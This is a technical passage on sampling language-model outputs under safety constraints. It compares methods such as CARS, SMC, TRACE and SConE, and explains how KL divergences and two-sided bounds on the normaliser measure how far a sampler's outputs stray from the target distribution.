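Sometimes a distribution is hard to sample only because of the order in which the text must be written. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can write these quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a left-to-right model has to factor the number it has just written. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, then for long enough documents, the output distribution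 of any efficient next-token model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the correct one.

These theorems rule out a general method, but particular rules may still be easy.

### Which safety rules fit

Ahmed and colleagues distinguish syntactic rules, about which tokens may appear where, from semantic rules, about qualities such as toxicity or politeness. A program can turn many syntactic rules into a compact structure for summing over continuations. Semantic rules usually take the form of a neural classifier applied to the whole output. Their example is the remark "he's got some attitude!", which sounds snarky although no single word in it does.

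Turning a neural classifier into such a structure is NP-hard even for a single neuron. A neuron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so counting the input combinations that pass resembles counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit.

| Safety rule | Exact method | Alternative if it is too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved tools, with arguments in a fixed format | CARS | Automaton with SMC |
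| No banned words in free text | Rejection sampling | Automaton with SMC |
| Nothing harmful in context, as judged by a classifier | Rejection sampling | SMC with estimated values, or refusal |

An automaton works well for detecting banned words, but it has to track characters rather than tokens, because a model can build the same word from different tokens. Rejection sampling is often enough, since most replies to most prompts contain no banned word.

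CARS gains almost nothing from a classifier that judges only finished replies. If the classifier marks a 100-token reply as unsafe, CARS can remove only that reply, whose probability may be one in 10⁴⁰, so the next draw is about as likely as before to be unsafe.

Many systems require a format and also use a safety classifier. CARS can still help with the format if the program records only format errors in the tree and applies the classifier to finished outputs. Suppose 1% of base outputs have the right format and 80% of those are safe. Plain rejection sampling needs 125 draws on average for each accepted output. Once the tree has removed nearly all format errors, the program needs about 1.25 draws, and the accepted outputs still follow the exact target distribution for both rules.

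A builder can also define the factor so that a reply passes only if every sentence passes. The program can then abandon a draw at its first bad sentence and still sample exactly. In the earlier example of ten sentences that each go wrong half the time, a draw lasts two sentences on average instead of ten. This saves computation, but the program still needs about 1,000 draws because Z is just as small.

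### Approximating the classifier

When rejection sampling is too slow, a builder can replace the classifier with a simpler one whose factor can be summed over possible continuations. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, give every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the weights of a text's tokens to get its factor. Because each token contributes separately, a backward calculation over a hidden Markov model (HMM) gives the exact average factor of the HMM's continuations. TRACE multiplies the language model's next-token probabilities by this average.

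TRACE fits the weights to an existing classifier's scores by comparing logarithms, which penalises mistakes on toxic text most heavily. Fitting takes about ten seconds, and generation takes 1.1 times as long as without TRACE.

On 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, TRACE reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 25.4% for GPT-2 Large to 2.6%. A model trained with DPO also reached 2.6%, but its text was less varied, with an entropy of 39.5, compared with 52.5 for TRACE and 52.1 for the base model.

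The paper also lists DExperts, but the DExperts figure comes from the earlier test, where the same base model scored 52.0%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

A product of token weights ignores context, so the word "kill" lowers the factor equally in a threat and in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Weng and colleagues found that their simple classifier matched the original scores clearly less closely than neural classifiers did. Toxicity is also a favourable test for this method, since much toxic text contains recognisable words, while instructions for something dangerous may contain none.

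Ahmed and colleagues keep the neural classifier and approximate it near one likely continuation. For each candidate token, their method SConE works as follows:

1. Write a rough continuation with a small auxiliary model.
2. For each position in it, compute which other tokens would fit there, treating the positions as independent.
3. Represent this whole neighbourhood of similar texts by the average of their embeddings, the vectors that the classifier takes as input.
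4. Estimate the average classifier score from the score and gradient at the one continuation.

The average embedding is exact for the simplified neighbourhood, but the real classifier is not linear and real continuations are far more varied. In the toxicity test described earlier, SConE left one of the 400 prompts with a toxic continuation, compared with 11 for best-of-n, though the test again used the same classifier to steer the model and to score the results.

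Both TRACE and SConE reweight locally with estimated prefix values, and neither corrects the remaining error. A builder could use either estimate, as long as it stays positive, as a twist function in SMC and compute the final weights with the full classifier.

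## Measuring how far the samples are from the target

Most samplers fast enough for everyday use draw from a distribution that differs from the target by an unknown amount. The KL divergence measures this difference, but estimating it usually requires a value for ln Z and sometimes exact samples from the target.

### The two divergences

Let q(y|x) be the probability that the finished sampler returns output y, and let w(y) = p(y|x)φ(x,y)/q(y|x) be the importance weight of that output. Substituting the definition of the target into each divergence gives the formulas that Zhao and colleagues use in their 2024 paper:

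KL(q‖target) = ln Z(x) − average of ln w(y) over outputs from q

KL(target‖q) = average of ln w(y) over outputs from the target − ln Z(x)

The first formula needs only outputs from the sampler. It gives a high value when the sampler returns outputs that are rare or forbidden under the target. The second needs outputs from the target, and gives a high value when the sampler neglects some of them. In the two-token example, the values in nats are:

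| Sampler | KL(sampler‖target) | KL(target‖sampler) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | infinite | 1.77 |
| Masking | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Always "A, safe" | 0.64 | infinite |

The base model misses nothing but returns forbidden outputs. The sampler that always returns "A, safe" does the opposite.

Adding the two formulas cancels ln Z, so a builder with samples from both distributions can compute the sum of the divergences without knowing the normaliser. For masking, the average of ln w is −2.09 over the sampler's outputs and −1.32 over the target's, so the sum is 0.77.

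With hard factors, a single forbidden output makes the first divergence infinite, because its weight is zero. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced a factor of zero with 10⁻¹⁶ to keep the logarithm finite. If a sampler breaks the rule 1% of the time, this replacement adds 0.37 nats to its divergence, whereas 10⁻³² would add 0.74. It is clearer to report the rate of forbidden outputs separately and compute the divergence on the rest.

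### Estimating ln Z

For a hard factor, Z is the share of base outputs that pass. In the toy case, 1,000 base draws give about 170 ± 12 passes, enough to estimate ln Z to within about 0.07. At Z = 0.001, similar accuracy requires about 200,000 draws.

Estimating Z from the average of the sampler's own weights can hide the parts of the target that the sampler misses. The sampler that always returns "A, safe" gives every draw a weight of 0.09, so the estimate of Z is 0.09 instead of 0.17. The first formula then gives a divergence of zero, even though the sampler misses about half the target.

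### Two-sided bounds

Zhao and colleagues solve this by bounding ln Z from both sides. The lower bound comes from ordinary runs of importance sampling or SMC. Their estimates of Z are right on average, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. So the average of ln(estimate) over many runs is at most ln Z.

The upper bound needs one exact sample from the target for each run:

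1. Put the exact sample in one of the K particle slots.
2. Run SMC as usual for the other K − 1 particles, but never drop the exact sample. Resampling may make extra copies of it.
3. Compute the estimate of Z from all K weights, and take its logarithm.
4. Repeat with new exact samples and average the results.

Including a target sample multiplies the probability of each possible run by a factor proportional to its estimate of Z. The average of 1/estimate is then at most 1/Z, so by the same fact about logarithms, the average of ln(estimate) is at least ln Z. The idea of running SMC from an exact sample comes from *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015). *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives a general proof that the gap between each bound and ln Z is a KL divergence over all the random choices in a run.

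Nobody can compute q(y|x) for SMC, because the same output can come from a vast number of different runs. But the divergence for the returned output can't exceed the divergence for the whole run, so the gap between the two bounds is an upper limit on KL(sampler‖target) + KL(target‖sampler).

Here are the bounds for the toy case, using importance sampling with masked draws. The correct value of ln Z is −1.772.

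| Draws | Lower bound | Upper bound | Distance between bounds | Actual sum of divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.095 | −1.324 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| 10 | −1.845 | −1.699 | 0.146 | 0.044 |
| 100 | −1.780 | −1.764 | 0.015 | under 0.001 |

A small distance between the bounds shows that the sampler is accurate, but a large one shows little, because the distance is only an upper limit on the error and can be far above it. Golowich and colleagues similarly object that the bounds are guaranteed to be tight only when SMC is already accurate.

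#### How many exact samples

An upper bound can be computed from a single exact sample, but it may be unreliable. Suppose a sampler returns "A, safe" almost always and "B, safe" once in a million times. With 100 draws, its lower bound is −2.41. If the exact sample is also "A, safe", which happens 53% of the time, the upper bound is −2.41 too, and the sampler appears perfect because the bounds match. If the exact sample is "B, safe", its weight is 80,000 and the upper bound rises to 6.7.

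If a part of the target makes up a share m of it, n exact samples will all miss that part with probability (1−m)ⁿ, and the evaluation won't show whether it is missing. A builder needs about 300 exact samples to have a 95% chance of including a kind of output that makes up 1% of the target.

These samples have to come from an exact method. A long SMC run or Markov chain may miss the same outputs that the sampler under test misses, and the upper bound could then fall below ln Z. Rejection sampling works if Z is large enough. For some tasks, exact samples take no extra work. Suppose the task is to write 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token ending. The base model can write 25 tokens, with the last 10 used as the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample for that ending.

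A builder who can't get exact samples can compute only the lower bound. Zhao and colleagues faced this limit when they raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power. Loula and colleagues also relied on a lower bound when they compared SMC methods on an 8-billion-parameter model.

### How trained samplers compared in 2024

Zhao and colleagues used their bounds to compare six trained samplers on small models. Four use a twist function to reweight the base model's next-token probabilities: contrastive twist learning, soft value regression, SIXO and FUDGE. The other two train the sampler directly. PPO minimises KL(sampler‖target), and distributional policy gradients (DPG) minimise KL(target‖sampler).

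For the toxicity task, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories generated 20 tokens, and the factor was a classifier's probability that the text was toxic. For the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" for 10 tokens, and the factor was the probability of a one-star review. The third task was the 15-token infilling task described above. Each cell gives KL(sampler‖target) first and KL(target‖sampler) second.

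| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| Soft value regression | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |

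On the toxicity task, PPO had the lowest divergence in the direction it minimises but did worse than DPG and contrastive twists in the other direction, as expected for a method that tends to drop parts of the target. The pattern was clearer in an easier version of infilling, with two tokens to write and one given. PPO's two divergences were 0.52 and 1.09, while DPG's were 0.16 and 0.14.

A divergence of 1.07 nats means that the sampler gives a typical target output (in the geometric mean) only about a third of the probability it should have. The infilling divergences are much larger, and the difference is visible in the text. Given an ending that began "others and make them feel safe", DPG wrote "Mia loved to help" before it, while the contrastive method wrote "Mia liked to", which makes the sentence ungrammatical.

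The smallest differences may be noise. Each average comes from 2,000 samples, so a figure could be off by about 0.10 on the toxicity and sentiment tasks. PPO's lead over DPG on toxicity is therefore slim, and contrastive twists and DPG are practically tied in the other direction. All methods shared one estimate of ln Z, so an error in it would shift every figure for a given task and direction equally, without changing the ranking.

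DPG probably did best at infilling because it could train on exact samples. In a separate toxicity test with a fixed number of training samples, replacing approximate samples with exact ones lowered its divergences from 2.35 to 1.51 and from 2.48 to 1.50. But generating exact samples by rejection took much longer. Collecting the 2,000 used in the toxicity evaluation took several hours, even though each text was only 20 tokens long.

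These figures measure how closely the samples match the target, not how safe they are. The target in the toxicity task was toxic text, so a sampler with a perfect score of zero would write toxic stories. The target also includes the classifier's mistakes, so it can differ from what its designers had in mind. When the researchers aimed for highly toxic text, one result was a story about a little girl who gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to hospital. The classifier rated it about 88% likely to be toxic, probably because of words such as "hurt" and "cry".

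### Tests on larger and newer models

Zhao and colleagues (2025) later compared larger trained models, with up to 1 billion parameters, by average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. By the formula for J, a return one point higher at β = 2 means that KL(model‖target) is 0.5 nats lower. This method doesn't require knowing Z, but it can only compare models with the same target, and it doesn't measure KL(target‖model).

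In their Lean experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues used two stand-ins for the divergences. Precision is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and it falls when a model returns outputs it shouldn't. Coverage is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, and it falls when a model loses solutions to hard problems. But a model that writes the same correct proof 256 times still gets full coverage for that problem.

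The two-prompt test that Golowich and colleagues used for SMC has a known answer. The base prompt might ask for a scene about a dragon, and the target prompt for the same scene as a news article. The factor is an output's probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt, so Z is 1, every prefix value is known, and running the model on the target prompt gives exact samples.

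They ran this on Qwen3-0.6B and compared samples by their average log-probabilities under both prompts. SMC's error fell as the number of particles grew from 2 to 128, and SMC was consistently more accurate than importance sampling or best-of-n. A builder can run the same test on a model of any size. This test is easier than many safety tasks, though, because the factor is never zero and is informative at every token. The comparison is also incomplete, since two different distributions can have the same average log-probabilities.

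### Measurements that mislead

Most of the usual measurements use only the sampler's own outputs, so they can't reveal what is missing. The table compares 100 draws from the sampler that returns "B, safe" once in a million times with 100 draws from an exact sampler:

| Measurement | Nearly always "A, safe" | Exact sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 100 | 100 |
| Average reward | 1 | 1 |
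| Pass rate | 100% | 100% |
| Estimate of Z | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Only the estimate of Z differs, and the builder doesn't know which value is correct. If the effective sample size included the rare "B, safe" draws in their proper proportion, it would be about 0.0005 instead of 100.

Researchers who train samplers for physics and statistics know this problem well. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) notes that an effective sample size computed from target samples does detect missing modes, but those samples can take a lot of computation to obtain. This version can also be unstable, so *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) reports only the version computed from the model's samples. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024) finds that the lower bound on ln Z also fails to detect missing modes, since it can be close to the true value even when the sampler has lost most of them, while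 the upper bound does detect the loss.

Average reward also hides rare failures, as the RePULSe test with two-token outputs showed. If a safe output earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, one unsafe output in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0001.

Task accuracy can improve as the sampling gets worse. Golowich and colleagues found cases of this on MATH-500. They suggest that sharper scores for partial solutions remove more of the wrong ones, but also some that would have led to correct answers. This would raise accuracy while moving the samples away from the target.

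When the classifier used as the factor also scores the samples, a high pass rate shows only that the sampler produces answers the classifier accepts. In the earlier example of a renormalised system, every answer passes, but 19.6% are unsafe.

### Checks to run

The checks below start with the sampler's code and end with the whole system. Z differs between prompts, so results should be reported separately for each type of prompt, such as ordinary requests and attacks.

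1. Test a case small enough to enumerate. Limit outputs to two tokens, compute the target exactly, and compare it with the sampler's frequencies. This catches coding errors such as the missing division in the early version of nested SMC.
2. Collect exact samples by rejection wherever Z permits, and compute both divergences or the two-sided bounds. If the sampler's probabilities are unavailable, mix its outputs with an equal number of exact samples and train a classifier to tell them apart. An accuracy of 70% on new outputs, beyond sampling noise, proves a total variation distance of at least 0.4. An accuracy of 50% proves nothing, because a better classifier might succeed.
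3. Have a judge that played no part in the factor or the training look for unsafe answers, and have people label some of the answers too. The judge's accuracy has to be measured on outputs that passed the factor. If 196 of 1,000 answers are unsafe and the judge misses half of them because it shares the first classifier's blind spots, the unsafe rate will appear to be 9.8%. This is the only check on the list that tests whether the target is safe.
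4. Compare the diversity of the outputs with that of exact samples. In the toy case, two independent outputs are identical 50% of the time under the target and 82% of the time under masking. More variety than the target has is not an improvement, as the potato example showed. For SMC, the outputs should come from separate runs.
5. Count refusals, including runs in which every particle failed. Leaving these runs out makes a sampler look better on exactly the prompts where it struggles.
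6. Measure the cost per returned answer, including discarded tokens and calls to the classifier. Then give rejection sampling the same budget. At Z = 0.17 it needs 5.9 draws on average for an exact sample, so an approximate method with 32 particles would have to justify its extra computation.
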